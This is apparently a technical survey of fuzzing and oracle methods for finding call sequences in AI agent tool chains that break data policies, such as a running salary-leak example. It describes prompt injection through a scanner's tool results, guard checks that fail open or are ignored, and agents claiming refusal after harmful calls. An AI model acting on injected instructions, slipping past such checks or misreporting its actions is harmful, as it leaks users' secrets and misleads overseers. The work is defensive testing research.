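An attack found in a model of the standard may fail on a real device because manufacturers leave out functions or add their own restrictions. Tookan, a tool from researchers in Venice and Paris, first probes a device to learn which functions and restrictions it has. It then builds a model from the responses, uses a model checker to search the model for attacks, and runs any it finds on the device. A successful run is a witness, a concrete trace that proves the breach.

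*Attacking and fixing PKCS#11 security tokens* (2010) reports that nine of 17 commercial tokens were vulnerable and the other eight had severely restricted functions. Steel later gave the count as 10 of 18 in *The Tookan device API analyser*. The research group secgroup, which publishes the results for each device, found it "discouraging" that every device able to wrap sensitive keys was open to attack. The other devices were safe only because they could not wrap sensitive keys.

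However, these figures include flaws that a single call could expose. According to secgroup's table, the first flaw Tookan found was a version of wrap-then-decrypt on only three of the ten vulnerable tokens. Six others returned the value of a sensitive key on request, which the standard forbids, and one did the same with a key labelled unextractable. In those seven cases the supplier broke its own contract in one call, so a conventional test would have found the flaw, though some of the seven may also have been open to longer attacks. On the other three, each call did what the standard allows, so only a search for sequences could reveal the problem.

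Focardi and Luccio eventually found a way to keep all the functions. Ordinary applications may call the whole API, but their exportable keys can be wrapped only under keys that a security officer has marked as trusted. Separate key managers create the trusted keys and never use them to encrypt or decrypt data. Focardi and Luccio used the Tamarin prover to prove that sensitive keys stay secret in their model for any number of users and keys, provided the officer and managers follow the rules. The protection depends on the trusted mark, which records part of a key's history that can't be learned from any single wrap request.

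### Profit as the condition to break

Financial services on blockchains have been a good target for synthesis. They run as small public programs, confusingly called smart contracts, whose functions anyone may call. In a flash loan attack, an attacker borrows a huge sum, makes a series of trades that distort prices, repays the loan and keeps the difference, all within one transaction. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *FORAY* that ordinary scanners struggle to find such flaws because they lie deep in the financial logic.

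Chen, Beillahi and Long (2024), in *FlashSyn*, synthesise flash loan attacks automatically. Whether a sequence of calls makes a profit or a loss depends on the amounts, so FlashSyn replaces the service's functions with approximations and searches for the sequence and amounts that would earn the most. Where the real outcome differs from the prediction, it corrects the approximation and tries again. It was tested on 16 services that had already fallen victim to flash loan attacks and on two practice challenges, and it succeeded in 16 of the 18 cases. In three cases it found a more profitable attack than the historical one. Because Chen and colleagues chose services with known flaws, the success rate does not show how often FlashSyn would find an attack on a service that has not yet been robbed.

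FlashSyn has an advantage over the salary agent's tester because profit is a single number that means the same thing for every service, so nobody has to write a new policy for each one. Profit is also already a condition on the whole sequence, since it is the difference between the starting and ending balances. A few agent policies, such as a daily spending limit, have this form, but a rule about who may read which page doesn't, and somebody has to write it down.

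### Contracts that cover the order of calls

Programmers do sometimes write contracts for sequences of calls. *Preventing Atomicity Violations with Contracts* (Sousa, Dias and colleagues, 2018) describes contracts in which a module's developer lists the calls that must run together without interruption. For example, a scheduler checks whether a task is ready and then runs it. Each call is safe by itself, but another part of the program may start the same task in between, and the scheduler then runs a task that is no longer ready. Checking programs against these contracts revealed a bug in Tomcat, a widely used web server, which its developers fixed. Someone has to realise in advance which calls belong together for this approach to work.

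In 2026, language models began to do some of that work. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Accord, a system in which language models write contracts for C libraries and build machine-checked proofs that the code satisfies them. Accord proved 259 functions free of memory errors, under stated assumptions. For most of the libraries, it also built a map of which calls may follow which, with a condition attached to each step. The paper calls this map an interface protocol.

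They use a small list library to show why proving each function separately is not enough. The contract for the function that adds an item guarantees only that some list exists afterwards, which is easy to prove. But the function that counts the items requires the list to be short enough for its counter, and nobody can prove that from the first contract. The contract becomes useful only when it states that the new list is the old one plus the new item. Similarly, a contract for summarise that guarantees only "shorter text" leaves open whether the salary figures survive. If the solver may choose either answer, it will report leaks that may not be real, but if the tester assumes that summarising removes the figures, the solver will miss a real leak.

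Accord also led to the discovery of a harmful call sequence in openHiTLS, an industrial cryptographic library. In its code for a digital signature scheme, a program is meant to choose an algorithm, then supply random bytes, then use them. Choosing the algorithm sets the required number of bytes to 16, and the function that accepts the bytes checks that their number matches. But the required number is zero until the program chooses an algorithm, so if the program calls that function first, it can supply no bytes and still pass the check. When the program then chooses the algorithm, the required number rises to 16, and the next function reads 16 bytes from an empty buffer, past the end of its memory.

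The contract that Accord wrote for the supply function required the program to have chosen an algorithm first. Li and colleagues note that the proof for that function did not need this condition. But a human reviewer saw it, considered what would happen in the opposite order and found that the library accepted calls it could not handle, so no solver constructed the sequence. Whether the program or the library is to blame depends on what the contract requires. If the maintainers had documented the required order, any program that ignored it would have been at fault. Instead, they treated the defect as the library's and removed the stored buffer.

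### When a language model writes the contracts

Most real code has no contracts, and agent tools usually come with only a description and a list of arguments. To test whether a language model could write the missing contracts, Granberry and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write them for 5,406 functions in 11 Python web applications, then used CrossHair to look for inputs that broke them. CrossHair runs a function with symbols in place of actual values, collects the conditions along each path, and uses a solver to find concrete values that meet the precondition and violate the postcondition. This tests one function at a time, not sequences of separate calls, but it depends on the quality of the contracts much as building a sequence from them does.

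With the contracts alone, CrossHair could run only 4.5% of the functions, because they constantly query a database that it cannot follow. After the language model had also written a stand-in for the database and the surrounding framework, CrossHair could run 81%. Reasoning about an agent's tools without calling them will require similar stand-ins for mailboxes, calendars and file stores.

CrossHair reported a failure in 2,113 functions. An auditing model sorted them as follows.

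| Verdict | Functions |
|---|---|
| Real bug | 241 |
| False positive | 1,281 |
| Fault of the testing tool, filtered out automatically | 562 |
| Failure inside an installed library | 29 |

Only 11% of the reported failures were real bugs. The false positives include both faulty contracts and database rows that could never exist, and Granberry and colleagues give no separate rate for the contracts. They attribute most of the problem to the simulated environment, so the result doesn't show that 1,281 contracts were bad.

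To remove false positives, the researchers wrote a test for each suspected bug and ran it against the unmodified application. This left 221 bugs found by CrossHair and another 829 that the language model had noticed while writing the contracts. The same model found 1,824 by reading the code without contracts or a solver, which suggests that a tester with limited time should start by having a model read the tool definitions. But the model alone missed about a third of CrossHair's bugs, mostly crashes on odd inputs such as an empty list. One author reviewed a sample of 50 of the pipeline's bugs without knowing which method had found them, and considered 72% real.

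Running each result catches false alarms but not breaches the search missed. Granberry and colleagues identify one error that raises no alarm, a postcondition that is too weak. In their shop example, a contract can require that an order's balance is never negative. If it required only that the balance is a number, a discount larger than the price would satisfy it.

Synthesis for agents can also miss a breach without warning if a contract's precondition is stricter than the tool's real check, because the solver considers only sequences that satisfy every precondition. If the contract for share_link requires a manager's approval and the real tool never checks for it, the solver will discard the sequence that leaks the salaries. When CrossHair analyses a program, by contrast, an overly strict precondition shows up as soon as some caller violates it. The tester can guard against the error by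 calling each tool in a test environment with its stated preconditions unmet and confirming that the tool rejects the call. Tookan's probing served the same purpose, since its models came from what each device accepted as well as what the standard prescribed.

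## How do agent tools differ from library and web APIs?

Fuzzers and solvers need a caller that makes exactly the calls they specify and a reliable description of what each call requires and does, but agent tools often come with neither.

### A model makes the calls

Someone testing an agent controls only the prompt, and the model may pick a different tool, ask a question or stop after two calls. Even when Wu and colleagues asked for a chain of calls step by step, agents followed it in only 27% of runs, though repairing the prompts raised this to 95%. A run that doesn't break the policy is weak evidence that the permissions prevent a violation, since the model may not have made the calls that would cause one. If every chain had a 27% chance of happening in each run, ten runs per chain would still miss about 4% of the chains. The share missed would be higher if some chains were much harder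 to provoke than others.

A tester can leave out the model and have a script call the tools directly. The tester then regains control over the order of calls and can see whether the tools permit the chain, but not whether the agent would ever produce it. This also skips the software between the model and the tools, which often contains the per-call checks. Keeping that software and replacing only the model is better, because scripted replies then go through the same checks as real ones.

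Coverage feedback, which Pythia used to pick promising tests, is also less useful for testing agents. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VeriGrey* that an agent can behave in completely different ways while running the same code, because the model makes the decisions.

### The software around the model

The per-call checks in that software may not work as intended. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 call sites in 40 popular open-source agents for missing checks. A call site is a place where the program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply, for instance by running the tool the model named. Missing checks are hard to find by reading code because nothing marks where a check should be.

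They therefore split the work between language-model agents that could not see each other's material. The first read the code and described the call site's purpose but not how it worked. The second saw only this description and wrote an expected contract, which listed the conditions the program should enforce before the call, in the request and after the reply. The third saw only the code and listed the conditions the program did enforce. The fourth compared the two lists. Human reviewers checked every step, in full or on a sample.

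Of the 492 call sites that could be judged against a contract, 26 (5.3%) met the whole contract, although 82% had some check in code both before and after the call. Programs tended to check the form of a reply, such as whether they could parse it, more than whether it named an action they had offered.

Weng and colleagues conclude that almost none of the call sites are safe, but their results suggest a milder conclusion. Each site had five or six expected conditions on average, and missing even a minor one was enough to fail. The researchers screened the 1,697 gaps by hand and judged 290 exploitable. Repairing 114 of the gaps would block or narrow an attack. The researchers grouped these 114 into 60 faults and triggered 38 of the faults in tests. A small patch stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases, and in 23 it also stopped every variant. The tests used one substitute model, so they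 do not show how often the faults would occur with each agent's usual model.

The study examines how programs handle model calls, not whether the tools meet their own contracts, but several of the faults would mislead a search for call sequences that break a policy. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional check that uses a model to decide whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. If the request fails or the model's reply is empty or unreadable, the code allows the call. In Skyvern, which operates web browsers, the policy check refused a click in every run, but the code that performed the click never read the decision. A fuzzer that relied on the configured rules would treat such calls as refused and drop every sequence containing them.

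The list of tools given to a model can also omit tools that the program would accept. JARVIS, a general-purpose agent, gives its model a list of candidate tools for each step. In all five runs of one test, the model named a tool that was in the full catalogue but not on the list, and the program accepted it. A search should therefore include every tool that the program can run, even those it doesn't offer to the model.

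### Text fits almost everywhere

In a web API, deleting a project requires a project identifier, and only a few requests return one. Most agent tools accept and return text, so almost any tool can follow any other. Wu and colleagues give the example of a tool that summarises documents and another that creates a database index. Both handle strings, so a fuzzer that compares types will link them, but no sensible task would use them in that order.

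A model can also write text itself. The earlier count of 50 valid sequences for the four-tool agent assumed that summarise and save_page had to wait for read_salaries. But the agent can save a page it made up, so only share_link has to wait for another call, and 185 of the 340 sequences are valid. The agent reads the salaries, later saves a page and later shares one in only 12 of these, so the proportion of valid sequences that can leak the salaries falls from one in five to about one in fifteen.

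The policy narrows this search much more than the types do. A tester who knows that a leak needs those three calls in that order can ignore the other 173 sequences.

### Links that no argument shows

Two calls can depend on each other even if neither passes anything to the other. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to copy a configuration file from an old project into a new one, and later to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contains a private key for an online service, so publishing the project reveals the key. The researchers saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku. The publish command does not mention the file, so a fuzzer that links calls by comparing results with arguments would miss the connection.

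Databases, search indexes and caches can carry data between calls in the same way. So can an agent's memory, which may last from one session to the next. If testers wipe that memory between tests, they will miss any chain of calls that starts in one session and ends in another. One solution is to treat several sessions as a single test and reset only at the end.

Whether a call sequence breaks a policy also depends on what the files and databases contain at the start. In the example above, the same two calls are harmless if the configuration file contains only debugging settings. A tester should plant recognisable fake secrets in the files and databases before the search, or many sequences that can break the policy will look safe.

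### Descriptions in place of specifications

An agent's model gets its information about what a tool does mainly from a description in ordinary language. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) presents a fuzzer built to find faults in these descriptions. A description may leave out a limit, cover only one of several uses, or not match the code.

To find crashes, ToolFuzz first fuzzes the tool without the agent and collects inputs that cause errors. A language model discards the inputs that the documentation rules out and, for each remaining input, writes a natural request that would lead the agent to use it. ToolFuzz then gives these requests to the agent. For example, one map tool rejects queries of 100 characters or more, but its description omits this limit, so a request to locate a long list of addresses makes it fail.

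Wrong answers are harder to detect because there is no known correct answer to compare them with. ToolFuzz writes several requests with the same meaning, such as one for a "grocery store near San Jose" and one for a "supermarket near SJ USA". If the tool's description is good, these should lead to the same call and result. ToolFuzz reports a fault only if the calls differ, the results differ and the agent's answer disagrees with a language model's prediction.

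Milev and colleagues tested ToolFuzz on 32 tools from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, and 35 that they had written themselves. ToolFuzz reported 1,156 requests as leading to wrong answers. They checked these by hand and found that 622 were real failures and the other 46% were false alarms. Two simpler methods, in which a language model just wrote difficult requests, found 11 and 15 real failures, and over 90% of their reports were false. For crashes, ToolFuzz found 41 distinct errors, about as many as the simpler methods (38 and 42), but it needed 3,297 requests, while they needed more than 20,000 each.

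One of the wrong answers involved a tool that searches PubMed, a database of medical papers. Asked for papers from 2020, the agent returned one from 2024 because the tool's description did not explain how to search by date. The experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Current models may guess such details correctly more often, but they still would not know everything a tool does just from guessing better how to call it.

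ToolFuzz would also miss a hidden effect that leaves the answer unchanged. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool that writes the correct file every time, as its description promises, but also sends the file's size to a metrics service. To find such effects, their software analyses the tool's code without running it, following data from the tool's arguments to library functions that use files or the network. It then produces a short list called a synopsis, which in this case shows that the content can affect both a file write and a network write.

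The analysis has to cover every possible run, so it cannot distinguish a tool that writes only to the project folder from one that writes anywhere. The proposed solution is for developers to put a small sandbox around each effect, which checks the actual file path or web address during the call. The same analysis confirms that every effect has a sandbox.

The researchers tested this on three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. Synopses alone blocked all three harmful versions but also one harmless version, while synopses and sandboxes together gave the right result in all six cases. The test was small, and the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves and assumed that a correct policy was available for each call. The prototype works only on tools written in Rust, and the analysis cannot track what happens inside shell commands, databases or web services.

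Even so, a fuzzer could use the synopses to find links between tools that do not appear in their arguments. If one tool writes files and another reads them, the fuzzer should try the two in sequence. The configuration-file leak shows the limits of this approach, because the agent published the project with a shell command.

### Tool lists that change

RESTler can work for hours from a specification it reads once, but an MCP server can change its tool list while an agent is using it. A chain of calls that was impossible at the start of a run may therefore become possible later. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested internet-facing servers for unannounced changes by requesting the tool list twice, with a 30-second wait or a tool call in between. Padilla gives no separate count of the servers that failed, so the test does not show how common such changes are.

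Padilla measured how often whole servers disappear. Of 464 servers that responded on 21 July 2026, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. Many of those were probably experiments or temporary deployments, and the sample excludes servers that run on a user's own computer. A company's internal tools are likely to be more stable.

Tools also change between versions. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced the histories of 515 servers and found that the latest versions had modified or dropped 54.6% of the original tools. The public MCP registry could not have shown these changes, because none of its 72,606 version records contained tool definitions, as Kraishan (2026) found in *Same Name, Different Server*. Among servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or web address, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the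 same name.

These figures exclude servers that have published only one version. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a study by Bharti that followed 19,099 servers for 89 days and found that only 8.6% rewrote their descriptions. But a tool's behaviour can change even when its description or version number stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical requests to tools on 16 servers for up to 77 days, and the responses of seven tools changed while every server kept the same version number.

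A test result applies only to the tools as they were during the test. Testers should save the tool definitions with each trace. Before relying on a result, they should compare the saved definitions with the current ones and repeat a few calls to catch changes that the definitions don't show.

### Results that act as instructions

Through prompt injection, a tool's result can determine which call an agent makes next, whereas a web service's response may supply an identifier for the next request but does not determine what that request will be. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user connects Gemini CLI to a third-party security scanner. The scanner returns ordinary warnings until the user trusts it, then returns an instruction to read a secret file and send its contents to a web address. Gemini CLI treated the basic version of this instruction as suspicious and did not follow it.

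To find out how an agent responds to instructions in the results of calls, a tester has to vary those results as well as the user's prompt. This multiplies the number of tests, because an instruction could arrive in the result of any call. A scripted search doesn't need these extra tests, because no model reads the results.

An agent may still act when its model's reply is a refusal. Weng and colleagues tested Codewhale, a coding agent that runs part of the model's reply as a program if it contains a certain marker. In one run, the model declined to run planted code, but its refusal mentioned the marker, so Codewhale ran two fragments of the explanation. An oracle should therefore check what the tools and the surrounding software did rather than what the model wrote.

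### Real accounts and real costs

Sending an email can't be undone, so testers use sandboxes or simulated tools, and their findings depend on how closely these match the real ones. Suppose the real share_link rejects any page labelled confidential. If the simulated version lacks this rule, the tester will find leaks that could not happen. The tester can catch these false alarms by repeating the chain on the real tool, with a test account and invented salaries. But if the simulation is too strict, it will hide a real leak, just as an overly strict contract does.

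The need for safe and repeatable tests also affects which tools researchers study. Milev and colleagues chose their 32 LangChain tools from a collection of 96 because these did not need an access key. Liu and colleagues left out MCP servers that needed keys, although most servers depend on keys or outside services. A key often gives access to an account that can send messages, change records or spend money, so published tests may provide the least evidence about the tools that could do the most damage.

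Running the model also takes a lot of time and tokens (the fragments of text by which suppliers usually charge). Wu and colleagues needed an average of 11,800 tool calls, 3.4 hours and 6 million tokens for each application. With a hundred tools, there are a million possible three-call sequences, and trying each one once at that rate would take more than a month and about 1.5 billion tokens. Each sequence would also need more than one trial, because the model may behave differently each time. It is better to search with scripted calls, which use no tokens, and then run the model only on the chains that break the policy.

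### What carries over

Fuzzers can still use dependency graphs to test agent tools. A tester draws an arrow from each tool to every tool that can use what it produces, including anything it leaves in a file or in memory. An agent's graph has many more arrows than a typical web API's, but the fuzzer follows them in the same way.

Once a script makes the calls, a fuzzer can also try every sequence up to a fixed length, as RESTler does, but the number of sequences makes this difficult. *ToFu* (2026), which describes a fuzzer for single tools, calls choosing useful sequences across large tool collections "an open problem".

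Testers can also shorten a failing sequence, as they do with ordinary software. They remove one call, run the rest, and keep the shorter version if it still breaks the policy, repeating this until they can't remove any more calls. Suppose the agent calls read_salaries, summarise, save_page, read_salaries again and then share_link. The second read_salaries call is unnecessary. The summarise call is too, if the tester passes the original salary list to save_page instead, which leaves read_salaries, save_page and share_link. If save_page rejects unaltered lists, summarise has to stay.

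The tester should also use a script to run shortened chains. If the model makes the calls, a shortened chain may fail only because the model made different calls. For the same reason, Adam and colleagues recorded each agent session once and replayed the same calls every time they compared their protections.

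## How can a test tell that a policy has been broken?

Every call in the salary leak succeeds, so a tester who watches only for crashes or server errors will miss it. If the share_link call failed, the salaries would stay inside the company.

Software testers call this the oracle problem. Generating a test is easy, but judging its result requires an independent statement of what should have happened. Oracles differ mainly in who supplies that statement and which evidence they use.

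### Rules that suit almost any service

Some rules hold for nearly every web service, so testers can write them once and reuse them. In *Checking Security Properties of Cloud Service REST APIs*, Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk (2020) added four such rules to the search method used in RESTler.

- Use after deletion: once a client has deleted an object, every later request for it must fail.
- Leaked resources: if a request to create an object fails, nobody may be able to use the object, and the attempt must leave nothing behind.
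- Hierarchy: if an object belongs to one parent, nobody may be able to reach it through another.
- User separation: one user's credentials must not give access to an object in another user's space.

Ordinary fuzzing rarely tests these rules, because nothing directs a fuzzer to request an object it has just deleted. Each rule therefore has a checker that sends extra requests after the fuzzer's sequence. For example, one checker requests the deleted object, and another repeats a successful request with a second user's credentials. The service should refuse these requests, so a success code indicates a bug.

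In an Office 365 messaging service, the hierarchy checker posted two messages and a reply to the first, then edited the reply through the second message's address. The service accepted the edit, so it had not checked which message the reply belonged to. In an Azure service, a malformed request to create a resource failed and the resource did not appear in the list, but the service then refused to create another with the same name. An attacker could have created any number of these unlisted remnants without using up a quota.

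The researchers tested nearly a dozen Azure and Office 365 services and found a handful of new bugs in almost every one. About a third were rule violations and the rest were server errors, and the services' owners fixed them all. They report no false alarms, which is plausible for such basic rules, although a service that lets users restore deleted files might break the first rule by design.

None of the four rules catches the salary leak. Three don't apply, because the agent deletes nothing, every creation succeeds and the page has only one parent. The user-separation rule comes closest, because an outsider can now read a page that belongs to the company. But share_link is meant to give outsiders access, so the rule would also flag sharing the canteen menu. The rules are based on how web services behave in general and contain nothing about this company's salaries.

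Even a general access rule can be hard to check from a service's responses alone. *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a newer check for services that answer "forbidden" when an object exists and "not found" when it does not. A stranger can use the difference to learn which objects exist, but "not found" is a legitimate answer to a user who owns the object's parent. The fuzzer therefore requests the parent with the same credentials. If it finds the parent, the result remains inconclusive.

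### Checking who can read what

Another kind of oracle checks the effects of the calls rather than their order, so the tester writes the policy as a statement about who can read what. After each run of the salary agent, a script can open every shared page from an account outside the company and search for invented salaries that the tester planted. It will catch the leak whether or not the agent called summarise, and it won't flag the menu.

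This check will miss a salary of 61,350 that the agent has rounded to "about 61,000". It will also miss a page that the agent shares and then withdraws, unless the check runs after every call. It may raise a false alarm if a page happens to contain the same number for another reason, so the planted salaries should be unusual. It covers only one run, so it can't detect the breaches that Pandey and colleagues describe, which appear only in a comparison of two runs.

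Often the trace doesn't contain the facts that determine whether a policy was broken. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three files, the "Team Reference Sheet", is a planning document that only managers and personnel staff may see. The agent can't tell this from the file name or anything else it sees.

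A program called Sentinel keeps a map of the organisation's people, documents and projects, with the restrictions on each. It treats every outgoing call as a proposed change to the map, applies the change to a copy and checks the result against seven rules. Suppose an agent reads a partner overview and a confidential financial report, then emails a combined summary to an outside partner. Sentinel adds a link from each document to the recipient. The rules allow the link from the overview but not the one from the financial report.

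Wu and Gong applied Sentinel to 599 completed traces that people had labelled. Sentinel missed 37 of the 304 violations and flagged five harmless traces. A deliberately simple check, which searched the visible text for sums of money and words such as "salary", missed 182 violations and also flagged five harmless traces. Sentinel had complete information about every person and document in the benchmark, so it would probably do worse in a real company.

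Sentinel would also need changes to detect the salary leak. Its rules for translating calls cover reading, sharing, emailing, forwarding and deleting, but not saving a new page. A tester would have to add a rule that a page inherits the restrictions on the text it contains, like the salary mark in the solver example. For emails, Sentinel links everything the agent has read in the session to the recipient, so it would report a leak even if the agent read the salaries and then emailed only the canteen menu.

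### Limits implied by a tool's description

A tool's description often implies limits on what the tool should do, and *ToFu* uses these limits as its policy. For example, one MCP server offers a tool that takes "the URL of the webpage to screenshot". When ToFu gave it the address of a file on the server's own disk, the tool returned a picture of the file. The call succeeded, so the only sign that the tool should have refused is the word "webpage" in its description.

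ToFu has 74 ready-made checks. Each covers one kind of argument, such as a file path or web address. It specifies hostile values to try and a condition that must hold. A language model reads each tool's description and selects the checks that apply, three per tool on average. It also decides how the tool should treat hostile values. Most tools should reject them or return something harmless, such as an empty list, but a tool that exists to run code should accept code. The model then writes some starting inputs, and a conventional fuzzer varies them for a minute per tool.

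ToFu uses ordinary code to check whether a policy has been broken. For tools written in Python, it records the files, commands and network connections that the tool uses, and reports any that break a condition, such as a file outside the permitted folder. For all tools, it also reports hostile values that the tool accepts but should have rejected.

ToFu tested 273 MCP servers and reported 508 candidate bugs. Its developers checked them by hand, discarded 103 that were not vulnerabilities and removed 152 duplicates, which left 253 bugs. One bug can affect several tools, and these affect 343 tools on 118 servers. ToFu found 3,405 tools in the servers' code, but only about 1,500 ran in each of three repeat runs, so the share of tested tools with a bug is closer to a quarter than a tenth.

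The bugs vary in importance. In 115 of them, a tool repeats part of its input without making it safe, which does harm mainly if a browser or another program treats the output as code. Another 64 let a caller reach files outside the intended folder.

About a fifth of the candidates were false alarms. ToFu also misses bugs when the language model selects the wrong checks. Running every check on every tool revealed 13 real bugs that the model's selection had missed, but over 90% of the reports on the newly flagged tools were false.

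ToFu tests one tool at a time, so it cannot detect the salary leak. It might find that save_page can write outside the company's internal site, but in the leak, every tool does what its description says. In effect, ToFu's policy is the set of tool descriptions. The people who wrote them probably weren't thinking of tests, and none of them mentioned the company's rule about salaries.

ToFu's developers suggest extending it to sequences by applying the same checks at each tool. That would find calls that become harmful only after an earlier call has prepared the ground, but it would still pass a chain in which every tool keeps its promise. (ChainFuzzer checks sinks instead, the operations where harmful data does its damage, such as running a command.)

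### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can read the trace and the company's policy as written and decide whether the run complied. Nobody has to turn the policy into code, and the model may recognise "about 61,000" as a salary. But such judges make many mistakes, and several researchers have measured how many.

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, tested a flight-booking agent against 20 policies. They checked 16 with code and the other four with a language model, including one that required the agent to get explicit confirmation before changing a booking. Two of the researchers also labelled 208 instances by hand. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports a judge's errors in 855 cases involving agents with a memory. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a committee of three recent models (Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3)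 reviewed 30 agent runs that people had also labelled. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in correct runs of a customer-support agent, so that the right verdict was certain, and had a small model check each step.

| What the judge looked for | Violations caught | Reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Four flight-booking policies | 90% | 24% |
| Breaches of confidentiality | 98% | 39% |
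| Unauthorised actions | 86% | 68% |
| Violations in 30 agent runs (committee) | 1 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| Planted customer-support faults | 86% | 100% |

The committee's result is based on only five violations, and the two people who labelled the runs at first disagreed about three of the 30. Mohammadi's judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but it usually missed promises the agent invented in its reply. When the same model saw only the user's request and the agent's final reply, it flagged 33 of the 100 correct runs. An even smaller model, told to check each step, flagged all 100.

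The confidentiality figures are the most relevant to the salary agent. That judge missed one of 62 breaches but raised a false alarm in 95 of 793 harmless cases, or 12%. If a fuzzer tried 10,000 sequences and ten of them leaked salaries, a judge with these error rates would report about 1,200 harmless sequences along with the ten leaks. But *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's errors can depend on the traces it reads, so rates measured on one agent may not apply to another.

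Some studies report better results. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), people checked 150 randomly chosen verdicts and confirmed 89.3% of them. But when one answer is much more common than the other, overall agreement can be high by chance. *AgentLTL* (2026) reports that a judge and a coded rule agreed on 77.6% of answers about whether the trace supported an agent's claims. Both rejected most answers, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance.

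Using a judge to guide a search can make the judge's errors worse. Mishra and colleagues trained a model to provoke violations and rewarded it when the judge reported one. Under one of the three training methods, the judge's reports of missing confirmations rose from 133 to 302, and a coded check confirmed none of them. A fuzzer that builds new sequences from the ones a judge flags could produce more false reports in the same way.

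A judge's findings also have to count towards the test result. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's food-ordering agent in *Catching One in Five*. In 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the automated test flagged none. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge did note 114 faults in order confirmation or the shopping basket, but its scoring form had no category for them, so it filed 113 under "brand voice". The test ignored the judge's scores anyway and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule.

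### Evidence-grounded verification

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that judges also took long, complex sequences of calls as evidence that an agent had completed its task, whether or not any call had changed anything.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, try to avoid such errors by having a language model write the check rather than give the verdict itself. For each test case, the model writes a Python program that looks for one forbidden result. The program runs after the agent has finished, while the test environment is still active, and always gives the same answer for the same evidence.

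The test first checks the state of the services that the agent used, such as the outgoing mail or a code repository. If the state doesn't show whether the policy was broken, the test checks the log of tool calls. It uses the agent's reply only when the reply itself is the breach, for instance because it contains a password. The test follows this order because an agent may claim to have refused after making the harmful call, and a call in the log may have had no effect.

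For the salary agent, the program would open the shared page from outside and search for the planted figures. If it couldn't reach the page, it would search the log for a share_link call on a page that contained the list. It would ignore any closing claim by the agent that everything had stayed confidential.

This method guards against false alarms better than against misses. A second model steers each test towards the forbidden result, and if it reports success, the program has to confirm this. If it reports failure, Feng and colleagues don't run the program and record that no breach occurred, so they miss any breach that the steering model didn't detect.

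Feng and colleagues report no error rate for the generated programs. Agents passed the checks for harmless tasks in 70.5% of runs, but the researchers acknowledge that a failure there may mean that the program or the starting state was wrong, so the figure doesn't show how many failures were the agent's fault.

A faulty program will repeat its mistake in every run. If it checks only for exact salaries, it will always miss rounded ones. But a person can read and correct the program before the search starts, while a model's verdicts can't be reviewed until the model has given them.

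### Turning a written policy into a check

The company's policy is that no salary figure may become readable outside the company. To write a program that checks this, the tester has to know whether a pay band or an average over three people counts as a salary figure, whether a contractor with a company account is outside the company, and whether the agent may send employees their own payslips at a private address. The answers depend on what the company wants, so the tester can't decide them alone, and the people who can may never have considered the questions. Having a language model judge the trace doesn't remove the questions, because the model will answer them itself, perhaps differently from one run to the next.

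Wu and Gong tested Sentinel under unusually good conditions, since they wrote both the test cases and the rules and gave it all the relevant facts. Even so, they attribute 29 of its 42 errors to situations the rules did not cover properly, such as sharing only part of a folder. A company would also have to collect the facts. A rule about personnel documents requires a list of those documents and of the people who may see them, and Wu and Gong point out that this information is usually spread across several systems.

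A check can also follow the written policy too literally. Mohammadi's customer-support agent has a written refund procedure that includes looking up the order, reading the refund policy and confirming that the customer is eligible. Eight coded rules based on this procedure missed two of the six kinds of planted fault entirely. An extra rule requiring the steps in the prescribed order caught every fault of one of those kinds, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed. Whether those runs were wrong depends on whether the company cares about the order of the steps or only about correct refunds.

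Before the search, testers can find many of these problems by trying the oracle on pairs of similar cases. Wu and Gong matched each violation with a harmless case that used the same kinds of action. For the salary agent, one pair could be a shared page with salaries and a shared page with the menu, and another could be an individual salary and a pay band. Whoever is responsible for the policy decides the right verdict for each case, and the tester corrects the oracle until its verdicts match. Finding a disagreement at this stage takes much less work than finding it after the fuzzer has run thousands of sequences.

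## How do fuzzers for agent tool chains work, and what have they found?

A script can call an agent's tools in any order, but to learn what the agent will do, a tester has to get the agent's model to make the calls. ChainFuzzer chooses a dangerous chain of calls in advance and rewrites the prompt until the agent makes those calls. VeriGrey changes the text that the agent reads and builds on any change that produces a new sequence of calls.

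### Working backwards from a sink

RESTler builds its sequences forwards from requests that don't depend on earlier ones, while ChainFuzzer works backwards from the sinks. Wu and colleagues gave ChainFuzzer a catalogue of Python functions that can do harm when an outsider controls their input. These functions run system commands or program code, send web requests, fill in templates or query databases. ChainFuzzer searches each tool's source code for these functions and traces their arguments back. It counts a tool as a sink only if the tool's inputs can influence one of those arguments, so a tool that always runs the same command doesn't count.

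For each sink, ChainFuzzer looks for tools that could supply its input. A direct dependency exists when one tool returns something that the next accepts, such as a web address or a larger object containing one. A stored dependency exists when one tool writes to a file or database and another later reads or runs the contents. In the earlier example of an agent that fetches a patch, the sink is the tool that executes the file. It has a stored dependency on the tool that writes the file, which has a direct dependency on the tool that downloads the patch.

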